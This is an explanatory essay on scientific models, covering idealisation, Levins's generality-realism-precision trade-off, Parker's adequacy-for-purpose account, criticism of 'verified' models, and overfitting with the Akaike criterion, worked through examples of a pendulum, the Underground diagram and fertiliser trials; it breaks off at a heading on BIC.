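# Models, world models and threat models

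## What a model is and how it simplifies

A model is a simplified stand-in for some part of the world, and people use it to answer questions about that part, which philosophers of science call the model's target. Examples include a wooden car in a wind tunnel, a street map, a set of equations for the climate and the metal structure that Watson and Crick built to work out the shape of DNA. Scientists often study a model because its target is too large, too slow or too complicated to study directly, and then apply what they learn to the target. Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on two kinds of model in particular, both of which share the strengths and weaknesses of other models. A world model represents how an environment behaves and what would follow from an action in it. A threat model sets out what needs protecting, from whom or what, and how harm could reach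 it.

### The model, the target and the user

In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed a definition that involves an observer, B. One thing, A*, is a model of another thing, A, insofar as B can get answers from A* to his own questions about A. If A is the world, the questions are experiments, and B can use the model to work out the result of an experiment without performing it. B has to translate the question into the model's terms and then translate the result back, which can be hard. For example, engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through a tank cannot find the real ship's resistance by multiplying the model's resistance by a hundred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, the relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear, so the engineers have to establish it first.

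Minsky called the relation "inherently ternary" because it holds among three things, which are the model, the target and the person asking the questions. Without the person, talk of a model's "essential features" is circular, because a feature is essential only to some question. The philosopher Ronald Giere later added the purpose as a fourth member. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives his formula as "S uses X to represent W for purposes P".

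A model needs to resemble its target in some respects, and it needs a user whose questions determine which respects matter. Some philosophers had hoped to define representation by likeness alone, but Mauricio Suárez and others raised objections that are hard to answer. Likeness runs in both directions, so a ship resembles its scale model exactly as much as the model resembles the ship, but only the model represents anything. Two laptops from the same production line are nearly identical, and neither represents the other. A user's declaration is not enough either. An ecologist could declare that Newton's equation F = ma stands for the numbers of predators and prey in a forest, but would learn nothing about the forest from it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anjan Chakravartty objects to accounts that mention only users and their inferences because the inferences would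 succeed by miracle if the model were not similar to its target in some way.

### An example: the London Underground diagram

The draughtsman Harry Beck devised the diagram of the London Underground in the early 1930s, and the network's operator still publishes a version based on it. The diagram keeps the order of the stations along each line and the places where passengers can change lines. It distorts direction, because the lines are drawn horizontally, vertically or at 45 degrees, however the tunnels bend. It also distorts distance. Leicester Square and Covent Garden, neighbours on the Piccadilly line, are about 260 metres apart, while more than six kilometres of track separate Chalfont & Latimer from Chesham at the north-western edge of the network. A reader couldn't work out that ratio from the gaps on the diagram. The diagram leaves out the streets above, the depth of the platforms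 and the timetable.

A passenger at Covent Garden who wants to reach Waterloo can see from the diagram in seconds that the route is one stop on the Piccadilly line to Leicester Square, then three stops south on the Northern line. But the diagram is a poor guide to whether to walk to Leicester Square instead of taking the train, because the gap between the two stations looks like any other. A visitor who trusts it may go down to the platform and back up again to save a walk of a few minutes. A geographically accurate map would show how short the walk is, but without the diagram's distortion of distance, the central stations would be crowded into a small patch in the middle of the sheet and their interchanges would be hard to read.

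The philosopher Gabriele Contessa used the London Underground to distinguish two meanings of "represent" that people confuse. The network's logo stands for the network, but nobody can plan a journey with it. A map lets people draw conclusions about the network, and some maps are more faithful than others. A map printed yesterday leads to fewer false conclusions about today's trains than one printed in the 1930s.

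People who use a familiar object such as a map know which of its features carry over to the target. The ecologist Richard Levins observed in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that everyone takes neighbouring places on a map to be neighbours in reality, treats the colours as arbitrary, and expects a microscope to reveal only the fibres of the paper. Users of mathematical models have no such settled habits, and they can easily mistake an artefact of the model for a feature of the target.

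### Theories, data, forecasts and AI systems

A theory is broader than a model. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is a theory, and one model within it is a pair of point particles that attract each other with a force that falls off as the square of the distance. Astronomers can use this model for the Earth and the Moon. Levins held that a model can deal with only a few components of a complex system at a time, and that a satisfactory theory is therefore usually a cluster of models. In logic, "model" has a different meaning: any structure that makes a given set of axioms true.

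A record of observations becomes something like a model once somebody cleans it and draws a curve through it. Suppose an astronomer records the positions of a planet, throws out the faulty readings and fits a smooth path to the rest. The astronomer can then use the path to estimate where the planet was on nights when nobody looked. Philosophers call the result a model of the data. The observations alone do not determine the shape of the curve, so the astronomer has added an assumption.

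A forecast is a single statement about what will happen. A meteorologist can get a hundred forecasts from one model of the atmosphere by starting it from a hundred sets of measurements. An old sailor can make a forecast without an explicit model.

The computing sense of "model" is the one most likely to mislead. Engineers call a trained AI program a "model", as in "large language model". The program contains a great many numbers, which a training procedure has adjusted until the program's outputs fit a large body of data. The name has a sound origin, since a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a sentence is a model of written language in Minsky's sense for anyone with questions about which words follow which. But people also use the same program to write software or answer customers, and in that role it is part of the world that other people need models of. "AI system"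 is a clearer name for the program and reserves "model" for representations.

### Prediction and probability

A prediction is a statement about something its author has not yet observed, specific enough that a later observation could count for or against it. It can be about the past, as when a geologist predicts what kind of rock, formed millions of years ago, a drill will bring up. Many useful predictions are conditional, stating what will happen if someone takes an action such as closing a valve. Predictions also vary in precision. A biologist might predict that a lake will hold 4,000 trout in June, or only that it will hold more trout than the river. The second prediction is easier to get right but less useful to someone setting a fishing quota.

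Predictions are often best given as probabilities, from 0 (certain not to happen) to 1 (certain to happen). If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and the day stays dry, that does not prove the forecaster wrong. To check the forecaster, we need many days with that forecast, of which about 70 in every 100 should be wet. Statisticians call forecasts that pass this check calibrated. If only 40 in 100 were wet, the forecaster was overconfident about rain. Forecasts can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, for example, a forecaster who says 30 per cent every morning is calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

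Some events have no similar past events to compare them with. A probability for such an event expresses how confident the forecaster is, and others can judge it only alongside that person's other forecasts.

The probability that a model is true is also different from the probability of a prediction made with it. Most scientific models contain statements that their makers know to be false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a pressing problem how anyone could have a positive degree of belief in such a model. This problem doesn't prevent someone from having a 70 per cent belief in rain tomorrow, even if they used a false model of the atmosphere to reach it.

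### Abstraction, idealisation and approximation

Abstraction means leaving a feature of the target out of the model. A model of the solar system may give the planets' positions at each moment but omit their colour, temperature and chemistry. In one usage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Martin Jones and Peter Godfrey-Smith, a pure abstraction is a true but incomplete description. Nancy Cartwright and others use the word more loosely to include leaving out a factor that affects the outcome. The description can then be false as well as incomplete.

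Idealisation means deliberately giving the target properties it does not have. A physicist calculating how far a puck slides may assume that the ice has no friction, although real ice has a little. A model can both leave out details and idealise. The same model of the solar system that leaves out colour may also treat the planets as perfect spheres, which they are not.

Approximation is close to idealisation, but John Norton drew a useful distinction between them. An approximation is an inexact description of the target itself. An idealisation introduces a second system, real or imaginary, to stand for the target. For example, saying that a pendulum on a wall swings there and back in roughly two seconds is an approximation. Reasoning about an imaginary pendulum, with a single point for a bob and a weightless string, is an idealisation when that pendulum stands for the one on the wall. For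 small swings, the imaginary pendulum's period is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length of the string and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A string one metre long gives a period of 2.006 seconds.

Approximations and idealisations need different checks. For the approximation, the user only has to ask how far off the figure is. For the idealisation, the user also has to ask whether the imaginary pendulum behaves like the real one in the respect that matters. It may do so for the period but not for how long the swinging lasts, since a pendulum without friction never stops. The two can also support each other. For example, a physicist may drop the friction term from an equation, which is an approximation, and justify this by pointing to the frictionless system, which is an acceptable idealisation.

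Many idealisations are temporary. The formula above assumes tiny swings. If the pendulum swings 20 degrees to either side, a standard correction lengthens the period by about 0.8 per cent, to 2.021 seconds. A physicist can then add air drag and the weight of the string. Each step brings the model closer to the real pendulum. Philosophers call idealisations that can be corrected in this way Galilean, after Galileo, who often started with the simplified case. Ronald Laymon stated the condition that makes it safe to reason from the ideal case: as real systems come closer to the ideal, their behaviour must come closer to the ideal behaviour. The puck meets this condition because it slides further as the ice gets smoother.

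The condition sometimes fails, and removing the distortion then destroys the model. The usual example is boiling. Statistical mechanics, the theory that derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the behaviour of its particles, describes boiling as a true break in a curve. The standard mathematics produces such a break only for infinitely many particles. For any finite number the curve is smooth, however steep. Similarly, the function tanh(nx) passes smoothly through zero for every finite n and jumps from −1 to 1 only in the limit of infinite n. A kettle holds a finite number of molecules, so the assumption is false, but a physicist who replaces infinity with the true number loses the break by which the theory defines boiling. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue from cases like this that some idealisations cannot be eliminated, and Batterman sees them as a sign of properties that emerge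 only in bulk. Jeremy Butterfield thinks such limits are compatible with reducing the behaviour of the whole to that of its parts. The dispute makes no practical difference to boiling water, because a litre contains more than 10²⁵ molecules and no instrument could distinguish so steep a curve from a jump.

Some distortions also do not need to be removed. Explanations of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, often assume that the molecules never collide. They do collide, but at low pressure the gas behaves as if they did not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Weisberg calls this minimalist idealisation, in which the modeller keeps only the causes that make a difference to the result. In Galilean idealisation, the modeller omits a factor that does make a difference, because the calculation would otherwise be too hard.

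### Levins's trade-off

Distortions can often be removed from a model, but removing all of them can be impractical. Levins considered what it would take in population biology, the study of how the numbers and genes of living populations change. A faithful one-to-one model would need perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would each take a scientist a lifetime to measure. The equations had no exact solution and were too much for the computers of 1966. Any solution would have been expressed as quotients of sums of products of parameters, which no biologist could have interpreted. Faster computers have since made such equations easier to solve, but have done little to make the quantities easier to measure or the solutions easier to interpret.

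Biologists have to simplify, and Levins claimed that they cannot maximise generality (how wide a range of systems the model covers), realism (how well its assumptions match the processes at work) and precision (how exact its results are) all at once. He described three strategies for dealing with this. Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured the few quantities that govern one species over a short period and made exact predictions for that case. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They wrote general equations for predators and prey that ignored time lags and the effect of crowding on a species' own growth, and hoped that the errors would cancel. Levins and Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They assumed only that a curve rises or falls, or bends one way or the other, and predicted inequalities, for example between tropical and temperate species.

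Whichever strategy the modeller picks, a result may depend on the simplifications rather than the biology. Levins's remedy was to study one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models agree, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." For example, three of his models, all quite different, led to the conclusion that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broad range of conditions.

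Another proposition, that a species with a high rate of increase will have a smaller average population, failed the test. Levins noted that one can derive it from the logistic equation dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, in which x is the population size, r its rate of increase and K the number the environment can support. But subtracting a term px for deaths from an outside predator can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

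Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, attacked the trade-off itself. They began by tightening the terms. As Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, quotes them, one model is more general than another if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect. They then compared two equations for the growth of a population of size N:

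dN/dt = rN  and  dN/dt = rN + αN²

The second model includes the first as the special case α = 0, so it covers everything the first covers and more. It also accounts for crowding, which the first ignores. Once r and α have numerical values, its predictions are just as definite. If adding a term can improve a model in several respects without making it worse in the others, a trade-off between them isn't inevitable.

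Levins answered that he had said no model can "maximise" every quality at once, while his critics had refuted the claim that no model can "increase" them all. A poor model can improve in every respect. As models get better, there is less room for such improvements, until gaining more of one quality means losing some of another. To refute him, someone would have to show that a single model can maximise every quality.

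Levins also disputed the example. Zero is mathematically just another value of α, but it describes a population without crowding, which to a biologist is a different kind of population. With r = 0.1 and α = −0.0001, growth stops at 1,000 individuals; with α = 0 it never stops. Each added term also has to be measured, and some can't be measured well, so a larger model may predict less precisely than a smaller one. Terms fitted to past data can also pick up its chance variation, which statisticians call overfitting. In 1993 Levins thought that the very large models of epidemics and the world economy had not been noticeably more precise than simpler ones.

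His third reply was that adding variables does not necessarily make a model more realistic. "Plant growth needs nutrients" is a realistic statement. A model that lists zinc and magnesium as the nutrients is more detailed but less realistic, because leaving out nitrogen at that level of detail is a serious misrepresentation. Realism also depends on the question. Early geneticists assumed that natural selection acts with constant strength, which was realistic enough for asking whether weak selection could change a population at all, but not once they asked how a changing environment affects it.

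The first reply works, but it makes Levins's claim close to trivial. Levins admitted that the claim had seemed to him "obvious to the point of triviality", and almost any set of competing aims will have a boundary of that sort somewhere. The claim is interesting because working scientists run into the boundary, and its defenders have turned from logic to scientific practice. Odenbaugh (2002), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs and Theoretical Population Biology*, argues that the objections miss the point because Levins was writing about what people with limited means can do when they model complex systems, and not only about the formal properties of equations. Weisberg (2006), in *Forty years of 'the strategy'*, reads the 1966 article as fundamentally a justification for using several idealised models side by side. Weather forecasting gives that reading some support. The US National Weather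 Service uses several models, each inaccurate in its own way, because attempts at a single model have produced less accurate forecasts.

A trade-off that comes from a modeller's limited means should change with those means, and recent work suggests that it does. In *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, Rice (2025) criticises the debate for focusing on how models represent and neglecting the practical trade-offs that modellers face. He examines three cases of one such trade-off and finds no strict theoretical limit in them. The best way to handle this trade-off depends heavily on the context.

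## When a simplified model is good enough for its purpose

The pendulum formula from the previous section, T = 2π√(L/g), leaves out the width of the swing. For a swing of θ radians to each side, the period is close to T(1 + θ²/16). Ten degrees is 0.1745 radians, so a 1-metre pendulum that swings 10 degrees to each side has a period of 2.010 seconds, about 0.19 per cent longer than the 2.006 seconds the formula gives.

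A student who times one swing of a pendulum with a stopwatch won't notice that the formula is off by about four thousandths of a second, because their timing can easily be off by a tenth of a second. But suppose a clockmaker uses the formula to build a clock whose hands advance by 2.006 seconds with each swing. The error repeats about 43,000 times a day, so the clock loses about 165 seconds a day. The same formula is good enough only for the student, so whether a model is good enough depends on its use as well as the size of its error.

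The clockmaker may not need a better formula. With an accurate clock for comparison, the clockmaker can build the pendulum to the length the formula gives, see how much time the new clock loses, and shorten the pendulum by just under 4 millimetres. With that correction, the formula is good enough for clockmaking too, as long as the width of the swing stays the same. If the oil thickens and the swing narrows from 10 degrees to 9, the clock gains about 31 seconds a day. The formula can't predict this change because it leaves out the width of the swing.

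### Adequacy for purpose

In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, and not only by how accurately and completely it represents its target. She treats a purpose as a goal, which can include conditions on how the user reaches it. For example, a scientist may want to predict an event for roughly the right reasons. Even when the final goal is practical, such as protecting a town from floods, the model usually contributes by helping someone predict, explain or teach something. The evaluator has to know what would count as success before judging the model, and may first need to make a vague goal such as "explain how this drug works" more specific.

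Parker defines adequacy in two senses. In one, a model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases from human activity caused most of the warming since 1950, and correctly concludes that they did. The model was adequate on that occasion, even if the same method would often mislead her about other changes in the climate.

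In the other sense, which concerns reliability, a model is adequate for a type of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve their purpose. Parker's example is a computer model of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a hurricane causes along a coast. Its developers want it to predict whether the water at certain places will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. The type of use is forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center following their established procedure under ordinary conditions, including a working power supply and a climate like today's. How likely success must be depends partly on how much is at stake. Parker doubts that a model could be reliable by luck, unless the type of use is so narrow that it covers only a few occasions.

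People can usually tell whether a model succeeded in a single instance only afterwards. A forecaster who has to decide tonight whether to recommend an evacuation needs reason to believe the model is reliable, and one correct forecast last year is little evidence of that.

In both senses, the model has to suit the target, user, method, circumstances and goal jointly. Much of the philosophy of models concerns only the relation between model and target, which the previous section described. Parker gives examples of models that fail for other reasons. A delicate physical model may be useless for teaching in a building that vibrates. A set of equations may be very accurate but too complex for its users to find the explanation they wanted. A computer model may predict badly because an idealisation in it enlarges the usual errors in the starting values, though it might predict well for a team with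 a better way of estimating those values.

Parker uses "fitness", which comes in degrees, for goals that can be achieved to a greater or lesser extent. If one teaching model would almost always raise pupils' knowledge of geography more than another, it is fitter for that purpose, though both may be adequate.

### Why a more faithful model can be less adequate

*Fit for purpose?* (Haasnoot, van Deursen and colleagues, 2014) describes a model for planning water policy in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. The planners wanted to protect the delta from floods and secure its supply of fresh water until the end of the century, without knowing how much the climate would change. They had to compare many "pathways" (sequences of measures taken over decades) in a decision programme that lasted five years.

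Speed matters in such a task. Suppose the planners want to try 50 pathways in each of 20 possible climates, for a total of 1,000 runs. A model that takes a day per run would need almost three years, while one that takes a minute would finish in about 17 hours. Even if the slower model is more accurate, the planners learn less from it about which pathway to choose, because they can try only a few pathways or have no time to revise the list after seeing the results.

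Haasnoot and colleagues built a simplified physical model and evaluated it with a list of yes-or-no questions that reflected the accuracy they needed. In one check, they used past years with measurements to test whether the part of the model that distributes water put a set of important lakes on the correct side of the level at which serious damage begins. An error of a few centimetres well away from that level would not change the answer. They also valued the model for being transparent and easy to adapt, which would help them explore options with the people affected. They concluded that the model was fit for screening and ranking policies, and that a complex model could supply more detail afterwards.

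So the complex model was a poor choice for the early stage but a good one for the later stage. In *An adequacy-for-purpose perspective for the environmental sciences*, Parker, Carey and colleagues make a similar point about researchers and environmental managers, who may choose the "best available" model or dataset when it doesn't suit their task. They add that a tool can be valuable without being state of the art, using lake and reservoir forecasting as their example.

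### How to test whether a model is adequate

Sometimes knowing how a model is built is enough to reject it. Parker mentions climate models that represent the ocean as a slab with no internal currents. Nobody can use such a model to learn how ocean currents will respond to greenhouse gases. The way a model is built can also count in its favour. If a species of mouse shares the relevant biochemical pathways with humans and is easy to house in a laboratory, researchers have some reason to expect that it will help them find out whether a drug works in people.

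Evaluators can also test the parts of a model separately. Engineers sometimes specify in advance that one component's results must come within, say, 5 per cent of the measured values. A component that fails such a test may still belong to an adequate model if another component reliably offsets its error. So before counting the failure against the whole model, evaluators need a view about whether the model's adequacy depends on all its errors being small or on some large errors cancelling. Cancelling errors can also be an easy excuse for a bad component, so anyone who appeals to them ought to say which errors cancel and by how much.

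An evaluator can test directly whether a simplified model is good enough by trying it on a sample of real uses and counting the successes. For a model that predicts the output of a group of wind turbines, the evaluator can compare predictions with actual output on many days and count the days when the predictions were accurate enough. Success on a large random sample of days is strong evidence, but success on a run of days with steady wind is much weaker evidence because output is easy to predict on those days.

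A model's prediction can't be tested directly until the event it concerns has happened. Engineers need to know before an accident whether their model can predict how radioactive material would spread from a damaged reactor. Most climate projections can't be tested directly even in principle, because scientists run a climate model under several scenarios of future emissions and at most one of them will occur. Even that scenario will provide only one outcome for the century as a whole, which is little evidence that the model is reliable.

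The remaining option is an indirect test, in which the evaluator checks the model on a different case and draws conclusions about the case of interest. The engineers can test whether their model reproduces the spread of other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there gives only weak support. In the Rhine study, one indirect test was to change the dikes in the model and ask experts and stakeholders whether the resulting reduction in flood damage was plausible. That test can expose an absurd model but will miss any error that the experts share.

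Evaluators usually apply several of these tests together, but they have no agreed way to combine the results. Parker points out that Haasnoot and colleagues judged their model adequate after answering yes to all their questions, but that they did not explain why those answers were jointly sufficient.

### The warning against "verified" models

Parker's article took up an argument that was then 25 years old. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, objected to the habit of calling computer models "verified" or "validated". Many of their examples were models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which scientists were using to judge whether a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, would be safe. The US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects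 the behavior of the real world".

Verifying a statement means establishing that it is true. Oreskes and colleagues argued that this is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, in which every component is fixed and known. A programmer may be able to verify an algorithm inside a groundwater model, but the whole model also depends on figures for how easily water passes through the rock. Geologists measure this at a limited number of points, usually on a much smaller scale than the blocks into which the model divides the ground. The model also depends on assumptions, such as that minerals and water have reached chemical equilibrium.

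If such a model makes a wrong prediction, the modeller often can't tell which assumption caused the error. A correct prediction is also hard to interpret, because different models can produce the same output and two mistakes can cancel unnoticed. Oreskes and colleagues illustrated this with an author who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds the author at home can't conclude that it is raining, because the author may have decided to work despite good weather. Likewise, although a true model would match the data, a match does not show that the model is true.

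Oreskes and colleagues also criticised a common procedure in hydrology. The modeller divides the data into two parts, adjusts the model until it matches one part, and then compares it with the other, calling this comparison "verification". The comparison usually goes badly and the modeller adjusts the model again, so the data meant for checking the model are also used to fit it. Oreskes and colleagues proposed calling the result "forced empirical adequacy", and asked readers to consider how differently that phrase would sound in an argument for the safety of a waste site.

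A review of five studies that compared models' predictions with what had happened years later found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Usually, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or the system had changed in a way they had not anticipated. Five studies from one field can't establish how often models fail in general, but they do show that a good match with past data does not guarantee good predictions.

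The vocabulary remained in dispute. Rykiel (1996) found that some writers on ecological models considered validation essential while others considered it impossible. Oreskes and colleagues preferred to describe models as "confirmed", which is a matter of degree, and to use plain words such as "good", "fair" and "poor".

Parker accepts the warning but thinks "confirmed" is also a problem, because a model with deliberate distortions is false from the start and data cannot make it more likely to be true. Parker had already made this point in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009) against the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who held that climate models are confirmed when their output fits observations. According to Parker, a good fit may instead confirm the hypothesis that the model is adequate for some purpose. If a model reproduces the average global temperature, that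 supports using it for questions about that average, but its users need separate evidence before they rely on it for rainfall in one valley.

Oreskes and colleagues also objected to a proposal, from a group working on nuclear waste models, that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose. The purpose in that case was compliance with federal regulations, which leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. They were also uneasy about a suggestion by C. F. Tsang, another writer on groundwater models, that people may have to relax a standard of performance when uncertainties mean it cannot be met. Someone has to decide what standard is still acceptable, and the modeller may not be the right person. This complaint is fair, and it still applies under Parker's account, because a model can be adequate for a badly chosen purpose.

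### Four objections

Judging how a model relates to five things at once is difficult, and it is often unclear whether climate models can predict long-term changes to within a stated margin of error. The philosopher Joel Katzav concluded that evaluators of climate models should give up on adequacy and ask whether the results are "real possibilities", meaning, roughly, things that we have no good reason to think could not be the case. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to achieve, so Katzav's proposal fits within her view. When nobody can tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, she recommends asking whether it is adequate for a related but less demanding one.

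A simplified model can be good enough if its purpose is only to show what is possible, but that purpose may be less useful than forecasting. An engineer who learns that a two-metre rise in sea level is a real possibility still doesn't know whether it is likely enough to justify a higher dike. Anyone who limits a model's purpose in this way should tell the people who rely on its results, who may otherwise mistake a possibility for a forecast.

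Some critics may find the view too narrow, because scientists sometimes want an accurate representation with no further use in mind. Parker answers that accurate representation can itself be a purpose. An evaluator can also first record where a model is accurate and decide later what it is good for. Treating accuracy as a purpose makes the view harder to refute, but for scientists with that aim, it also makes the view hard to distinguish from the one it was meant to replace.

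For Parker, a highly accurate model can be inadequate because its user can't follow it or the method is careless. That can also seem unfair, since the fault lies with the user or the method, but the judgment applies only to that context of use, and the same model may be adequate in many others. Scientists often have to work with an imperfect method because it is the best they can manage, and they need to know whether the model will do the job under those conditions. Calling the model inadequate also doesn't imply that it should be changed. Training the user or improving the method may work better, just as the clockmaker could keep the formula and adjust the pendulum.

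The remaining objection is that the view hides the value of accuracy by treating speed and ease of use as equally important. As computers get faster, perhaps only accuracy will matter in the long run. Parker agrees that accurate models are desirable for many purposes, but she expects the limits of human understanding to persist and says that her view is meant for today's science. This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Suppose two models predict equally well today, one because its errors are small and the other because two large errors cancel. If conditions change so that one of the large errors grows, the second model will fail, while the first will probably keep working. It is therefore worth giving up some speed or ease of use for accuracy when a model has to work in conditions that nobody has yet observed. Parker's account can allow for this, but only if the evaluator remembers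 to include those conditions in the type of use.

### "All models are wrong"

The statistician George Box wrote in 1976 that all models are wrong, and in 1979 he added that some are useful. The first part holds for the many models that idealise, or simplify by including something false, but it is debatable as a literal claim about all models. Some philosophers regard models as objects or structures, which can't be true or false any more than a wooden car can, and a model that only leaves out details may contain nothing false.

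So to discredit a model, a critic has to show both that an assumption is false and that it matters for the model's purpose. Winsberg and Harvard illustrate this with a subway map in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*. It doesn't matter much that the Broadway line isn't really orange, but showing two nearby stations as a single dot would be a serious flaw, because passengers would think they could change lines there without leaving the system.

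A false model can still lead to true conclusions. The pendulum formula assumes a swing of no width, yet a student who uses it to conclude that the period is between 2.00 and 2.02 seconds is right. Box said only that some models are useful, and finding out which ones takes the kinds of test described above.

Some models are less wrong than others. Adding the term θ²/16 still doesn't make the pendulum formula exact, because the full correction is an endless series of ever smaller terms. At 10 degrees, leaving out the remaining terms would put the clock off by about 0.3 seconds a day, compared with 165 for the textbook version. Both formulas also ignore the air and the temperature of the rod, so a clockmaker who wanted an accuracy of one second a day would have to consider those next.

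## Why a simpler model can predict better

The water planners in the Rhine delta accepted a less detailed model because its speed made it adequate for their purpose. A simpler model can also predict new data more accurately than a complex one, even when the simpler model is false and the complex one is true.

### Overfitting

A model overfits when it follows both the lasting pattern in past data and the chance variation, which makes it predict new data worse. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2021) imagines someone who notes that a bus arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. The hypothesis that the bus comes at about 12:00 is a few minutes off each day. The hypothesis that its arrivals cycle through those three times fits the data perfectly but is a poor guide to future arrivals.

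Models overfit more easily when they have more parameters, the numbers a modeller adjusts to fit the data. A straight line, y = a + bx, has two. A parabola, y = a + bx + cx², has three, and it becomes a straight line when c is 0. The best parabola therefore fits past data at least as well as the best line, even if the true relation is a line. A modeller who looked only at the fit would never have a reason to choose the line.

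The same thing can happen with a single parameter. Suppose a grower spreads a new fertiliser on one of two neighbouring plots and records how many more kilograms the treated plot yields. The true average gain, which the grower doesn't know, is 0.5 kg, and individual results vary around it with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2 kg. Model A fixes the average gain at 0, which is false. Model B correctly assumes only that there is some average gain, and estimates it by averaging the results so far.

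Five pairs of plots give gains of 3.1, −0.4, 2.5, −1.4 and 1.7 kg. Their average is 1.1 kg, so B predicts a gain of 1.1 kg for the next pair, while A predicts 0. B fits the five results better, with an average squared error of 2.96 against 4.17 for A. But by chance, these five gains averaged more than the true average of 0.5 kg, and B's prediction includes that excess. A will predict better on new plots because 0 is closer to 0.5 than 1.1 is.

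### Bias, variance and noise

To see whether this sample is typical, we can work out each model's expected squared error on a new result. Call the new result Y, the true average μ, and the prediction P. P depends on which data the grower happened to collect, so let E(P) be its average over all the data sets of the same size that the grower might have collected. The error is then a sum of three parts:

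Y − P = (Y − μ) + (μ − E(P)) + (E(P) − P)

When we square this and take the average, the products of different parts drop out, because the new result varies independently of the old ones and both kinds of chance deviation average zero. That leaves

expected squared error = (E(P) − μ)² + variance of P + σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of single results. The difference E(P) − μ is the bias, or how far off the predictions are on average. The variance measures how much the prediction would change from one data set to another. The last term is irreducible noise, which would remain even if the grower knew μ exactly.

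Noise adds 2² = 4 to the expected squared error of both models. A always predicts 0, so it has no variance, but its bias of −0.5 adds 0.25. B has no bias, but it predicts the average of n results, which adds a variance of 4/n. With five results, B's variance adds 0.8, more than three times what A's bias adds. The two models are level at 16 results, and B predicts better with more. In general, A predicts better when n is below σ²/μ². If the true gain were only 0.1 kg, A, the false model, would predict better until the grower had 400 results.

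The grower can also compromise by using half of B's estimate. That prediction has a bias of −0.25 and a quarter of B's variance, so its expected error beyond the noise is 0.0625 + 1/n. This is lower than the error of either A or B when the grower has 6 to 47 results. Statisticians call this method shrinkage.

| Results collected | Error of A | Error of B | Error of half B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
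| 5 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

### Akaike's criterion

The grower can't calculate these errors, because they depend on the true average. Holding back some results as a test would help, but there are few to spare when n is 5. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a way to estimate how well a model will predict from the same data that the modeller used to fit it. The Akaike information criterion is

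AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, and ln is the natural logarithm. L is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed data with its best-fitting parameter values. (For quantities such as weights, L is a probability density.) A lower AIC is better. The term −2 ln L is larger when the fit is worse, and 2k is a penalty for flexibility.

If the results scatter in a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known standard deviation of 2, then −2 ln L equals n ln(8π) + S/4, where S is the sum of squared errors on past data. For the five pairs of plots, S is 20.87 for A and 14.82 for B. A has no fitted parameters and B has one, so their AICs are 21.3 and 21.8. A grower who follows AIC chooses A because its AIC is lower, although B fits the past data better.

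The example also shows where the penalty comes from. On past results, B's average squared error is expected to be 4 − 4/n, which is below the noise variance of 4 because B's estimate was fitted to those results. On new results, it is expected to be 4 + 4/n. The gap is 8/n per result, or 8 over all n results. Dividing by σ² = 4 to match the scale of −2 ln L gives 2, the penalty for one parameter.

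A's AIC minus B's is nm²/4 − 2, where m is the average of the n results. The expected value of m² is 0.25 + 4/n, so the expected difference is n/16 − 1. This is zero at n = 16, which is also where B begins to predict better. The two match only on average, and B has the lower AIC in about 35 per cent of data sets with 16 results and about 86 per cent of those with 100. At n = 16, a grower who chooses the model with the lower AIC for each data set has an expected error of about 0.30 beyond the noise, compared with 0.25 for always using either model.

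Norton applies AIC to a case where most people can compare its result with their own intuition. Someone tosses a coin 100 times and must either assume that the coin is fair or estimate its chance of heads from the tosses. AIC favours assuming that the coin is fair if the number of heads is between 43 and 57, and favours the estimate otherwise.

According to Akaike's theorem, AIC multiplied by −½ is an unbiased estimate of the fitted model's average log-likelihood on new data. "Unbiased" means that the estimate's errors cancel out over many data sets. The theorem assumes that the new data come from the same process as the old, and that the sample is large enough for the fitted parameters to be roughly normally distributed across data sets. In the fertiliser example, however, the result is exact for any sample size.

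Norton adds that the true process must lie within the family of hypotheses under test. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, assume only that a larger family contains both the truth and the candidates. This weaker assumption seems right for comparing models, since at least one of them is often false. Model A is false, for example, and its AIC is still an unbiased guide because A has no fitted parameters. But when a modeller fits the parameters of a family that is far from the truth, 2k may be the wrong penalty.

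### BIC and minimum description length

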